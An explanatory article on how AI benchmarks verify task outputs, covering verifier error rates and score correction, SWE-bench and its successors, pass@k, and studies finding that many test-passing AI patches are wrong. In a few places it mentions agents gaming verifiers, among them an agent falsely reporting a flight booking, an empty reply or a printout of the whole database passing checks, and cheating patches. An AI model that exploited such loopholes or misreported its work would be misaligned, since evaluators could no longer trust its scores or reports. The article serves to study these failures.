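# How benchmarks verify AI task outputs: automated tests and human acceptance

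## What a verifier does and how its errors change a score

A benchmark for AI systems is a fixed collection of tasks and a procedure for scoring a system's outputs. The system receives a task, such as a bug report and a copy of the faulty program, and returns an output, such as an answer, a document or a changed program. A verifier, which may be a program, a person or another AI model, then decides whether the output counts as a success. The score is usually the share of tasks that the verifier marks as successes. A lenient verifier raises the score and an overly strict one lowers it, even if the system being tested stays the same.

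A score also depends on what the verifier inspects. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, describes an agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions with software tools) that books flights. The agent's final message may say that it has booked the seat, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A verifier that reads only that message will pass an agent that falsely reports a booking.

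Automatic checks are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they tend to reject valid answers in an unexpected form. Model judges handle free-form work better, but their verdicts can vary from run to run and need checking against human ones. Human experts are slow and expensive. Benchmark developers have mostly chosen among these methods based on cost and convenience. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching against a stored answer, 17.1% on a model judge and 13.0% on human ratings.

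### One bug fix and three questions about it

Suppose a function in a free software library counts the days between two dates, and its count is one day short whenever 29 February falls between them. A user reports the fault, and a person or an AI system rewrites the lines responsible. This set of changes to the program's files is called a patch. To offer it to the project, its author opens a pull request, which is the patch plus a request to include it. A maintainer, one of the people who decide what enters the project, reads the pull request and either asks for changes or merges it, which makes the patch part of the project's main code.

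One might ask whether the patch makes the function behave correctly, whether a responsible person would accept it, and whether it is worth money to someone.

The answers can differ for the same patch. A patch that treats every year divisible by four as a leap year is wrong, because 1900 was not one, but a car-hire firm whose bookings all fall in this decade would still pay for it. Another patch might get every year right by copying forty lines that already exist elsewhere in the library. The maintainer may well send it back, since the project would have two copies of the same rule to keep in step. A correct, tidy patch that the maintainer merges is no use to the car-hire firm if the firm runs an old version that will never receive the update.

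Hidden tests are programs that check how an AI system's output behaves, and the system does not see them while working. They don't check whether a person would accept the output, though people often read the scores that way. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would have declined roughly half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports.

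### False acceptance and false rejection

For each of the three questions, an output is good if the answer is yes. A verifier makes a false acceptance when it passes a bad output and a false rejection when it fails a good one. Whether a verdict is an error therefore depends on the question. If the tests pass the patch with the forty pasted lines, the verdict is correct when the question is about behaviour but a false acceptance when it is about merging. A test suite therefore has no single error rate that holds for every use of its score.

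False rejections often come from something the task description left out. Anthropic mentions tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that required a script but didn't specify where to save it, though the tests checked only one location. In another case, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the simulated customer a better result than the benchmark's designers had foreseen, and the benchmark recorded a failure.

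*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) gives a rather extreme example of false acceptance. The airline part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, includes impossible requests, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, which an agent should recognise and refuse. The verifier counted an empty reply as a correct refusal, so a program that always returned nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent running on GPT-4o.

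### From error rates to the observed score

Three numbers determine the expected score. Let q be the true share of good outputs, a the false acceptance rate (the share of bad outputs that pass) and r the false rejection rate (the share of good outputs that fail). Good outputs make up q of the total and pass at the rate 1 − r. Bad outputs make up 1 − q and pass at the rate a. The observed score p is the sum of the two streams:

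p = q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a

If q = 0.5, a = 0.2 and r = 0.1, out of a hundred outputs the verifier passes 45 of the 50 good ones and 10 of the 50 bad ones, so the score is 0.55. The verifier misjudges 15 outputs, but the score is only five percentage points above the true value of 0.5 because the two kinds of error partly cancel.

Ten of the 55 passing outputs are bad, about 18%. This share is a different quantity from a, and the two can differ widely. With the same verifier and a weak system (q = 0.1), 9 good and 18 bad outputs pass, so two thirds of the passes are bad. With a strong system (q = 0.9), about 2% are. Because the share depends on both the verifier's leniency and the system's quality, a result obtained by inspecting only passing outputs cannot be applied to another system without further assumptions.

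Collecting the terms in q gives the same formula in a handier form:

p = a + (1 − a − r)q

This is a straight line. A system that never produces good work still scores a, and a flawless one scores only 1 − r. In the example the whole range from useless to perfect shrinks to the stretch between 0.2 and 0.9, and a real gain of ten points shows up as seven. (If an empty reply counts as bad work, the do-nothing program on τ-bench had q = 0, and its 38% is a direct reading of the floor for that kind of output.)

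The raw score equals the true value at q = a/(a + r), which is two thirds here. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that a model judge's raw score is too high below this crossing point and too low above it. With a = 0.3 and r = 0.1, the crossing point is 0.75. A benchmark can therefore overstate the ability of early models and understate that of later ones, even if the verifier stays the same. Near the top of the scale, false rejections cause most of the error.

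### Working back to the true share

If a and r are known, one can solve for q:

q = (p − a)/(1 − a − r)

In the example, the correction gives (0.55 − 0.2)/0.7 = 0.5, the correct value. Rogan and Gladen described a version of it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for AI evaluation. To estimate the error rates, evaluators have people label a sample of outputs as good or bad, run the verifier on the same sample, and calculate how often it errs in each group. The method treats the human labels as correct, after any disagreements among the labellers are settled.

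The denominator, 1 − a − r, measures how well the verifier separates good work from bad. When a + r reaches 1, the verifier passes both at the same rate, so the score doesn't measure quality. If the sum exceeds 1, passing is evidence that the work is bad. A small denominator also magnifies errors in p well before a + r reaches 1. With a = 0.5 and r = 0.3, the denominator is 0.2, so an error of two percentage points in p becomes an error of ten points in q.

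Small labelled samples also add noise. In one case that Lee and colleagues work through, with a = 0.3, r = 0.1 and a raw score of 0.3, it takes about 200 labelled outputs to narrow the confidence interval to under ten points, even with unlimited test tasks. The formula also can't correct for a verifier that fails to detect the problem at all. *Catching One in Five* (2026) applied the correction to a model judge that looked for defects in the conversations of a commercial transaction agent. In one batch, human reviewers had confirmed 23 defects but the judge flagged none, which made the numerator zero or negative and so the corrected number of defects zero or less.

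### When the better model gets the lower score

If a and r are the same for every model and a + r is below 1, the line slopes upward and a better model has a higher expected score. Errors then shrink the differences between models' expected scores without changing their order. People who defend benchmarks as a way to compare models often rely on this, whether or not they say so.

The error rates belong to a pairing of verifier and system, though. One model's wrong patches may crash at once, while another's run smoothly and fail only on inputs that the tests never try. The second model then enjoys a higher false acceptance rate from the very same tests. This is enough to reverse a ranking:

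| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good outputs, q | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| False acceptance rate, a | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| False rejection rate, r | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Good outputs that pass, q(1 − r) | 0.450 | 0.495 |
| Bad outputs that pass, (1 − q)a | 0.150 | 0.045 |
| Observed score, p | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Model B does more good work than model A but scores six points lower. Correcting both scores with error rates measured on model A gives A the correct score of 0.50 but gives B 0.40, which widens the false gap to ten points.

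Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows the same thing happening with real models. Two model judges graded answers by Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark with known answers. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw verdicts put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates widened the deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points, with confidence intervals that excluded the true difference. This happened because both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones when grading Gemma. The denominator 1 − a − r was 0.09 and 0.18 for Gemma, compared with 0.38 and 0.53 for Qwen.

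Using separate error rates for each model removed the confident mistake, but made the intervals too wide to be useful. An estimator that starts from the human-labelled sample of each model's own answers, and uses the judge only to refine the resulting estimate, did better. It found the right winner but overstated the lead. These results cover one subject and two small models, and the same judges did less badly in mathematics. Still, it seems unwise to trust a gap of a few points between two models unless somebody has checked the verifier on the outputs of both.

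### Validity, or the way from "passed" to "useful"

Even if a and r are known for each model and the correction works, the corrected score does not by itself show that a model would be useful at work. A team leader who reads that a model truly fixes 60% of the bugs in a benchmark might still draw that conclusion. Validity is how far a score supports the conclusion people draw from it.

The concept of validity comes from psychological and educational testing. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) adopts a version in which validity belongs to an interpretation of the score, not to the benchmark itself. The same result can give good support to "this model fixes more bugs of this kind than that one" but very little to "this model can do a programmer's job". The paper's procedure is to state the intended conclusion, list the conditions under which it would follow, look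 for evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the conclusion to what the evidence supports.

For the team leader, the conditions must all hold. First, a pass must mean that the task succeeded, and success must require the skill in question. Zhu and colleagues call these outcome validity and task validity, and they found each kind of flaw in seven of the ten agent benchmarks they examined. Second, the result must hold for new bugs of the same sort, which requires enough tasks, a fair sample of them, and no contamination (problems or their solutions in the model's training data).

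*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) separates two tests that apply when generalizing from such bugs to the job. Content validity means that the tasks cover the whole ability, not only the part that is easy to score. A benchmark of well-described bugs, for example, leaves out finding out what a confused user wants. Predictive validity means that high scorers do better after deployment, which one can only learn by following them there.

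Only 53.4% of the benchmarks reviewed by Bean and colleagues came with any argument or data to show that they measured what they claimed to, 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare models, and fewer than a tenth consisted of complete real-world tasks. The review stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies published without peer review, so it may not describe the newest coding benchmarks well.

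Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a famous image-recognition benchmark, by following the original recipe with new pictures. The models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new version, but their order stayed the same. A benchmark may therefore rank models correctly even when its success rates are unreliable, provided the verifier treats the models alike.

The last step in the chain is the buyer's decision, and two buyers can both be right to read the same score differently. If a firm's programmers read every patch, each false acceptance takes up some of their reading time, but the firm may still benefit from patches that nobody would merge unchanged. METR's *Research Update* estimated that test-passing patches took 26 minutes to repair on average, for tasks that took people 1.3 hours from scratch, though this is a very rough estimate based on four patches. If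 a firm merges patches automatically, the same false acceptance puts a fault in its running product.

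## How hidden tests grade a code change

A test only runs the changed program and compares the result with the expected one, while a programmer who reads the patch can object to anything in it. The best-known benchmark built on such tests is SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023).

### From a merged fix to a benchmark task

SWE-bench builds its tasks from existing pull requests. Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 of them from twelve popular Python projects and kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request filed with the project), and that changed the project's test files. Programmers often add a test along with a fix to keep the bug from returning. A script split each pull request by file name. Changes to test files became the hidden tests, and everything else became the gold patch, the human-written change used as the reference.

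The researchers then ran the tests without the gold patch and again with it. They kept a task only if at least one test failed without the patch and passed with it. They also tried to drop tasks whose tests called a function that only the gold patch created, since nobody could guess its name from the issue. This left 2,294 tasks, about one for every forty pull requests.

Suppose the fix to the day-counting function went through this process. Its author added a test that expects two days between 28 February and 1 March 2024. The old code returns one, so the test fails until the fault is fixed, which makes it a fail-to-pass test. The same file already had a test for the same dates in 2023, when the answer is one day. The old code passes that test and the new code should too, so it is a pass-to-pass test.

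### Grading a patch

The model receives the issue and the project's code as it stood just before the fix. It sees neither the tests nor the gold patch. Once it has handed in a patch, the grading program does the following:

1. It resets the code to its earlier state and installs it with the software versions it needed at the time.
2. It adds the hidden tests.
3. It applies the model's patch. If the patch is malformed, a script tries to repair it, and if it still doesn't apply, the model fails the task.
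4. It runs the test files that the original pull request changed.
5. It looks up every fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass test in the log, and counts a missing test as a failure.
6. It marks the task as resolved only if all of these tests passed.

Four possible answers to the day-counting issue would fare like this:

| Patch | 2024 test, expects 2 | 2023 test, expects 1 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes nothing that matters | 1, fails | 1, passes | Not resolved |
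| Adds a day to every count | 2, passes | 2, fails | Not resolved |
| Treats every fourth year as a leap year | 2, passes | 1, passes | Resolved |
| Follows the full calendar rule | 2, passes | 1, passes | Resolved |

The crude second patch fails the pass-to-pass test. Neither test checks the year 1900, so the third and fourth patches get the same result.

SWE-bench gives no partial credit, so a patch that passes 99 of 100 tests fails. The median task has 51 pass-to-pass tests but only one fail-to-pass test, so often only one test checks that the fault is fixed. Brand and Denain point out in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (2025) that the grading program skips test files that the original pull request didn't change, so a patch can break a feature tested in those files and still pass.

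### SWE-bench Verified

Some of the original SWE-bench tasks were close to impossible. In one, a user reported that scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, ignored an option called "copy". The hidden test required a deprecation warning with the exact wording that contributors had agreed on in the pull request discussion, which the model could not see. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how OpenAI worked with the benchmark's creators to try to remove such tasks.

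OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 randomly chosen tasks, with three reviewers for each. They rated two possible faults from 0 to 3: whether the issue left the task unclear, and whether the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. OpenAI discarded a task if any reviewer rated either fault 2 or 3. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, leaving about 540. OpenAI kept 500 of these, favouring tasks that would take a developer more than an hour, though only 45 of the 500 were that long.

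GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. An easier mix of tasks could explain part of the rise, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, most clearly among the easier ones. This suggests that many of the discarded tasks were unfair, not just hard. Both of the faults that reviewers rated lead to false rejections. Reviewers could report overly lenient tests only in a free-form comment, so the screening offered much less protection against false acceptances.

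### SWE-bench Pro

By 2025 leading models were solving over 70% of SWE-bench Verified, and 161 of its 500 tasks needed a change of only one or two lines. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da et al., 2025) introduced longer tasks. Its gold patches change an average of 107 lines in 4.1 files, compared with 33 lines in 1.7 files for the original SWE-bench. Of its 1,865 tasks, 731 are public, 276 come from start-ups' private code, and 858 are held in reserve to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public ones.

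The grading works as before, but the task descriptions are different. A long change leaves more room for harmless choices, such as the name of a new function, that make a test fail. People therefore rewrote each issue, added a list of requirements based on the tests, and gave the names that the tests use where necessary. One task is to add Google Books as an extra data source for Open Library, an online book catalogue. Its requirements specify the name of the function to write and the exact form of a web address.

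Without these additions, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop to false rejections, which probably explain much of it. But the requirements also specify what to build, so some of the extra failures may be real. The additions also narrow what the score measures, because the model no longer has to work out what an unclear request calls for.

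Neither benchmark is still a useful measure of frontier coding ability. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI cited contamination and faulty tests as reasons to stop reporting Verified scores, and recommended Pro instead. The best pass rate on Pro's public tasks then reached 80.3%, up from 23.3% eight months earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, concludes that every leaderboard should have an audit trail, including the hidden requirements that its tests assume and a second score on any cleaner subset of tasks.

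### Why tests are attractive, and the limit built into them

The older way to grade generated code was to compare its text with a reference solution. This works badly because there are many ways to write the same function. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reports that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones on BLEU, a standard measure of text overlap. Tests check how the code behaves, so a model's solution doesn't have to resemble the reference. Programmers also judge each other's work partly by tests, since new code is usually expected to pass them before it is added to a project.

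Like other automatic checks, tests are cheap to run and repeatable, and they apply equally to every model. Repeatability takes some care, though. The research group Epoch AI uses only the 484 of Verified's 500 tasks that it has validated on its own machines, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. Scores also depend on the scaffold, the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions. Brand and Denain note that GPT-4o scored 23% with one scaffold and 33.2% with another. The default leaderboard for Verified on the SWE-bench website now uses the same environment for every model.

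The deeper difficulty is that developers wrote these tests for a different purpose. When the developer of the day-counting fix wrote the 2024 test, the fix already existed and a maintainer was going to read it. The test only had to show that this change worked and keep later changes from breaking it. It didn't have to catch the every-fourth-year patch, because nobody had proposed one and a maintainer would probably have noticed the mistake. The benchmark removes the maintainer's review and uses the same test to separate all correct solutions from all wrong ones. OpenAI notes that developers wrote the overly strict tests to validate a specific change, not as a standard for any solution. The same is true of tests that are too weak.

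One remedy is to check the graders themselves. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) presents 100 tasks that practising engineers wrote for the benchmark, with graders that award partial credit. Before a task is released, its grader must give full marks to the reference solution and zero to both the untouched code and a change that does nothing. Nearly half of the tasks also include other patches that the grader must classify correctly, such as valid alternatives, lazy fixes and attempts to cheat. These control patches make the graders more credible, but they cover only the right and wrong solutions that someone anticipated. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 67.3% on the benchmark and GPT-6 Astra 63.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

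### One try or several

A model can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next, so a score also depends on how many tries it allows. The measure pass@1 is the chance that a single try passes, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k tries does. Chen and colleagues estimate it by running the model n times on a task, where n is at least k, and counting the c tries that pass:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

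Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of those choices that contain only failures. The fraction is therefore the chance that k randomly chosen tries all fail. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

Suppose a model passes three of ten tries at a task. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 7/10 = 0.3. For k = 3, there are 120 ways to choose three tries, 35 of which contain only failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 35/120, or about 0.71. The shortcut 1 − (1 − 0.3)³ gives 0.66, which is too low on average because it in effect allows the same try to be chosen more than once.

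Two models with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@3 scores. A model that passes three of ten tries on every task has a pass@1 of 0.30 and a pass@3 of 0.71. A model that always passes the same 30% of tasks and never passes the rest scores 0.30 on both.

Pass@k measures the benefit of extra tries when something picks out a passing try whenever there is one. On a benchmark the hidden tests do this, but a user may not have them. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters with Codex-S, an early code-writing model, and HumanEval, their set of 164 short programming problems. Codex-S solved 37.7% of the problems with a single try. With 100 tries per problem, it solved 77.5% when the tests picked the answer. When the pick was instead the answer to which the model gave the highest average probability, it solved 44.5%, which is about a sixth of the gain made with the tests.

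A programmer in this position has to read the candidate patches or write tests for them. Brand and Denain therefore think pass@1 from a single run is closer to what users of coding tools experience. Some scaffolds produce several patches and choose one to submit. This is a fair way to earn a pass@1 score if the scaffold doesn't use the hidden tests to choose, but it costs more per task.

Extra tries also give wrong patches more chances to pass the tests. If a model writes ten wrong patches for a task, and each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. Real tries resemble one another, so the effect will usually be smaller.

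An airline wants its booking agent to get the same request right every time, so the chance of at least one success in k tries is the wrong measure for such jobs. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) proposed pass^k, the chance that all k tries succeed, in *τ-bench*, the customer-service benchmark. The estimate is C(c, k)/C(n, k) for c successes in n tries. With three successes in ten tries, pass^3 is 1/120, or less than 1%, compared with 71% for pass@3. On the benchmark's shop tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on one try, but its pass^8 was about 25%. Consistency is still a problem on hard coding tasks. On 80 of Pigott's 100 tasks, no model earned full credit in all five of its runs.

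### Checking an end state

τ-bench has no program to test, so its verifier looks at a database. In one task a simulated customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items, but would settle for whichever saves the most money. The agent passes if the return of the bottle is the only change to the shop's database and its replies contain two amounts that the customer asked about. The conversation itself can go any number of ways.

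This works only if there is a single right outcome. Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions to allow just one, ran every shop task more than forty times, and looked for ambiguities in the tasks where the agent rarely or never succeeded. They concede that the right end state may not be enough, since an agent might break the shop's rules by processing the return without the customer's confirmation. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026) adds that checking the end state doesn't measure efficiency or how well the agent dealt with the customer.

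Grading only the final state also lets a benchmark use the same checks however an agent did the task. *Anchor* (2026) does this for tasks in Odoo, a program for running a business, whether the agent worked through code, a browser or the screen. For tasks on a whole computer, *OS-MAP* (2025) extracts files and settings from a virtual machine and compares them with a target. Building these checks took a good deal of reverse engineering to find where each program keeps its data.

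Zhu and colleagues recommend that such a check accept every end state a successful agent could reach and also cover things the agent should not have changed. The second requirement serves the same purpose as a pass-to-pass test. They found that checks tied to live websites also become outdated. In OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, website changes had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks, which lowered one agent's score on that part by 28 percentage points.

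### Exact answers, speed and proofs

For a question with a short answer, the verifier can compare the reply with a stored answer. If the stored answer is "1/2", a strict comparison rejects "0.5". Some verifiers also require a format that the task doesn't specify, such as a reply that begins with "Answer:". Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that such unstated assumptions lowered measured performance by 5.3%. A looser check accepts any reply that contains the stored answer, but then an agent can pass by listing every possibility. On a few τ-bench tasks, an agent could pass by printing the whole database.

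Other tasks require a faster program, so the verifier needs a threshold, such as running at least twice as fast as the old version. Timings vary with the machine and whatever else it is running, so a program near the threshold can pass on one run and fail on the next unless the evaluators use the same hardware and repeat the measurement. The verifier also has to check that the faster program still gives the right results. KernelBench, a benchmark of code for graphics chips, did this with random inputs that varied in value but never in shape or memory layout. Zhu and colleagues estimate that KernelBench overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

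Mathematical proofs allow a much stricter check. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program confirms that every step follows from the rules. The proof covers every case that the theorem mentions, whereas a test tries only a handful of inputs. A wrong proof can pass only if the checker has a fault or the proof relies on an unwarranted extra assumption. But a sound argument still fails if it skips a step that the software cannot fill in.

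The formal statement may still not match what its author meant. For example, the claim that there are infinitely many twin primes, which are pairs of primes two apart, should be written as "for every number N, there is such a pair above N". If the author leaves out "above N", the pair 3 and 5 works for every N, and the checker accepts a trivial one-line proof. Only a person who compares the statement and its definitions with the original question is likely to notice. Software specifications can have the same problem. If the specification for the day-counting function treats every fourth year as a leap year, a program can provably meet it and still wrongly count 1900 as a leap year.

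## Incorrect work that passes the tests

In the day-counting example, the patch that treats every fourth year as a leap year passes both hidden tests, although it wrongly counts 1900 as a leap year. Researchers working on automatic program repair encountered this problem well before language models wrote code.

### Plausible and correct patches

Early repair tools took a faulty program and its tests, and tried one edit after another until every test passed. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined the patches produced by three of these tools, including GenProg, which an earlier paper had credited with fixing 55 of 105 bugs. Qi and colleagues called a patch plausible if the repaired program gave the right output for every input in the test suite, and correct if it fixed the fault. The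 overwhelming majority of the reported patches were not correct. Most were not even plausible, and had been reported as passing because the software that checked them contained errors.

Most of the plausible patches amounted to deleting functionality. For example, if a program crashes while it checks a password, removing the check stops the crash. Qi and colleagues also built Kali, a repair program that only deletes functionality. It produced at least as many plausible patches and correct patches as the three older programs.

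*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) describes two studies from 2015. Martinez and colleagues read 84 Java patches that had passed the tests and judged only 11 correct. Smith and colleagues found that tests hidden from the repair program helped expose its wrong patches. SWE-bench also hides its tests, but a wrong patch can still pass if no test uses an input on which it fails.

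### Adding tests to short problems

In one HumanEval problem, the code must return the elements that two lists have in common, in sorted order. ChatGPT's code sorted them correctly but then converted the result to a set, a Python data type that keeps no order. It still passed HumanEval's tests because the numbers in those tests happened to come out in order. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, caught the mistake by using the list 6, 8, 1 for both inputs.

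The tool EvalPlus creates extra test inputs in two steps. ChatGPT reads the reference solution and proposes about 30 demanding inputs for each problem. An ordinary program then generates up to a thousand variations, for instance by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list. EvalPlus runs the model's answer and the reference solution on every input and compares the results.

"Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?" (2023) added tests to HumanEval, a benchmark of Python programming problems, raising the average per problem from under 10 to 764. The new tests caught incorrect solutions that had passed the original ones. GPT-4's score fell from 88.4% to 76.2%, and ChatGPT's fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. Phind-CodeLlama, an open model that had been about two points behind ChatGPT, scored almost four points above it on the expanded tests.

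Extra test inputs help only if the task defines the correct result for them and the reference solution is right. A function that returns the n-th prime number has no agreed behaviour when n is −3, so Liu and colleagues wrote explicit input conditions for 83 of HumanEval's 164 problems and discarded any input that broke them. They also found faults in 18 of the benchmark's reference solutions, including a date checker that rejected 31 December 1999.

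The choice of tests mattered more than their number. With a selection of only about 16 tests per problem, GPT-4 still scored 78.0%. When Liu and colleagues instead added only enough tests to run every branch of the reference solution, GPT-4 scored 86.0%, close to its original result. A test can run a line of code without checking whether the line does the right thing. When they added tests that had already caught other models' wrong answers, GPT-4 scored 78.7%.

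### From short problems to real projects

A patch to a real project is harder to test in this way, because a new test may first have to set up files, objects or a database. Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *SWE-Bench+*, compared patches by hand. They took 251 patches that an agent running on GPT-4 had written for the original SWE-bench and that had passed every test. They judged 78 of them, or 31%, to be wrong, incomplete or in the wrong part of the program. (In another third, the issue or its comments already contained the solution, which is a separate problem.)

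Comparing patches by hand can also produce errors. In one example, reviewers judged a patch wrong that lets a program iterate backwards through an ordered set. Their objection was that it reverses only the keys of the underlying dictionary, while the gold patch reverses the whole dictionary. But in Python, iterating backwards through a dictionary yields only its keys, so the two patches probably do the same thing.

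Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *UTBoost*, had GPT-4o write extra tests, ran them on both the gold patch and the AI patches, and inspected the cases where the results differed. In a task from seaborn, a plotting library, a curve-fitting function must handle missing values in x and y. The original test has missing values in both. One AI patch removed them from x and y separately and raised an error if the lengths then differed, so it passed the original test but failed when only x had missing values.

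The study found weak tests in 36 tasks across SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task version, and counted 345 wrong patches that the benchmark had passed. Some of these passed because the program that reads the test log sometimes recorded a line of description as the name of a test, and so failed to check the test itself. Fixing this error alone exposed 143 wrong patches, some of which the study's new tests also caught.

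### PatchDiff

Wang and colleagues examined 877 passing patches from three agents that had solved 53% to 62% of SWE-bench Verified. They first ran the test files that SWE-bench skips, leaving out tests about coding style and tests with inconsistent results. This showed that 7.8% of the passing patches were wrong and lowered the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 percentage points. One patch made the web framework Django save session data in an older format, but Django's existing function for reading that format could not read the result.

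To find errors that no existing test catches, they built PatchDiff, which searches for a test on which the AI patch and the gold patch behave differently. It works as follows:

1. It skips an AI patch whose code is identical to the gold patch apart from comments.
2. It runs the project's tests under both patches and records the chain of function calls from each test to the changed code. The first function in the chain that belongs to the program, and not to the tests, becomes a target. Developers already test this function directly, so they probably have expectations about its behaviour.
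3. It selects up to ten targets with the shortest chains and collects the relevant code around them.
4. It gives both patches and this code to a small language model, GPT-4o mini. The model has to reason about how the patches differ and write a test that passes under one and fails under the other. It gets ten tries per target and up to two rounds of repairs.
5. It discards tests that exercise anything other than a target, and runs the remaining ones 20 times under each patch. A test survives if it passes every time under one patch and fails at least once under the other.

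PatchDiff found such a test for 260 patches, or 29.6%. The projects' own full test suites miss more than four fifths of these patches. For example, SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics, is supposed to reject points with imaginary coordinates, but it wrongly rejected ordinary points too when a user switched off automatic evaluation. The gold patch corrects the check for imaginary numbers. The AI patch skips the check whenever evaluation is off, so SymPy then accepts imaginary points as well as ordinary ones. PatchDiff's test tries to create an imaginary point and checks that SymPy raises an error.

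### Why different behaviour is not proof of error

If the end date is before the start date, one patch to the day-counting function might return a negative number and another might raise an error. The bug report about 29 February doesn't specify which behavior is correct, so a test that gives different results for the two patches doesn't show that either is wrong.

Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the 260 divergent patches and found that 22 (28.6%) were certainly wrong. They judged four correct. For two of those, the gold patch had changed something unrelated to the issue, and for the other two, the test used inputs for which the program's behaviour is undefined.

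They could not decide about the remaining 51. One of these patches fixes an error in saving a figure object from the plotting library Matplotlib. With this patch, a reloaded figure loses its link to the canvas, the object Matplotlib draws it on. With the gold patch, the canvas remains accessible. The bug report covered only the error, and neither it nor the project's code shows whether anyone needs the canvas afterwards.

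In 27% of the inspected cases, the AI patch differed from the gold patch because it made an extra change, and in 5% because it left one out. Tests written to confirm a particular fix are poorly suited to catching extra changes. Faulty extra changes accounted for 8 of the 22 wrong patches.

From this sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that about 11% of all passing patches are wrong. Applying the 28.6% to all 260 divergent patches gives about 74 wrong ones. Another 23 patches failed the full test suites but weren't flagged by PatchDiff, which brings the total to about 97 of the 877 passing patches. The researchers put the resulting inflation of the agents' scores at 6.4 percentage points in the introduction and 6.2 in the abstract, and don't explain the difference.

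The discrepancy is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimate. If all 51 undecided patches were wrong, the same calculation would give about 31% instead of 11%. Better tests cannot narrow this range much, because the issues don't specify what the program should do.

### SWE-ABS

PatchDiff writes new tests for each AI patch. SWE-ABS (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead produces one stronger test suite per task, which can grade any number of patches. The language model GPT-5 carries out most of this process, in two stages.

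The first stage looks for code that the tests never run. GPT-5 reads the issue, the gold patch and the original tests, and writes further tests for unusual cases. It then reviews its own tests and loosens any that only the gold patch would pass, such as those that require the exact wording of an error message. Next, an analysis program finds the lines in the same function or class that affect the changed lines or depend on them. If the tests miss any of these lines, GPT-5 writes tests that run them.

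The second stage looks for mistakes that the tests fail to detect even in code they run. It uses mutants, which are deliberately altered versions of a program. To create them, GPT-5 writes patches that are meant to be wrong but still pass the original tests. Three model judgements, combined by majority vote, then determine whether each mutant is relevant to the issue and whether it behaves differently from the gold patch. If a wrong mutant passes the new tests, GPT-5 writes another test to catch it. If a mutant that behaves like the gold patch fails a new test, GPT-5 loosens that test.

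One mutant concerns Astropy, an astronomy library that had to read a case-insensitive file format. In these files, "NO" marks a missing value. The mutant accepts "NO" and "no" but not "No", and it passed the tests because none of them used the mixed-case spelling.

The mutants improved the tests more than covering missed lines did. GPT-5's initial tests rejected at least one patch that had passed the benchmark's own tests in 190 of Verified's 500 tasks. Covering the lines those initial tests missed raised the count to 198, and the mutants raised it to 251. Liu and colleagues similarly found on HumanEval that running every branch caught few wrong answers.

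### A password that is not a string

The task django-10973 concerns the command that opens a PostgreSQL database from Django. A patch must supply the database password to Python's subprocess.run function through the environment variable PGPASSWORD. Environment variables can hold only strings (text), so the gold patch converts the password with str(passwd), while 25 AI patches leave it unchanged. Those 25 patches pass the original test because its password, "secret", is already a string. They fail the new tests, which include the number 123456 as a password.

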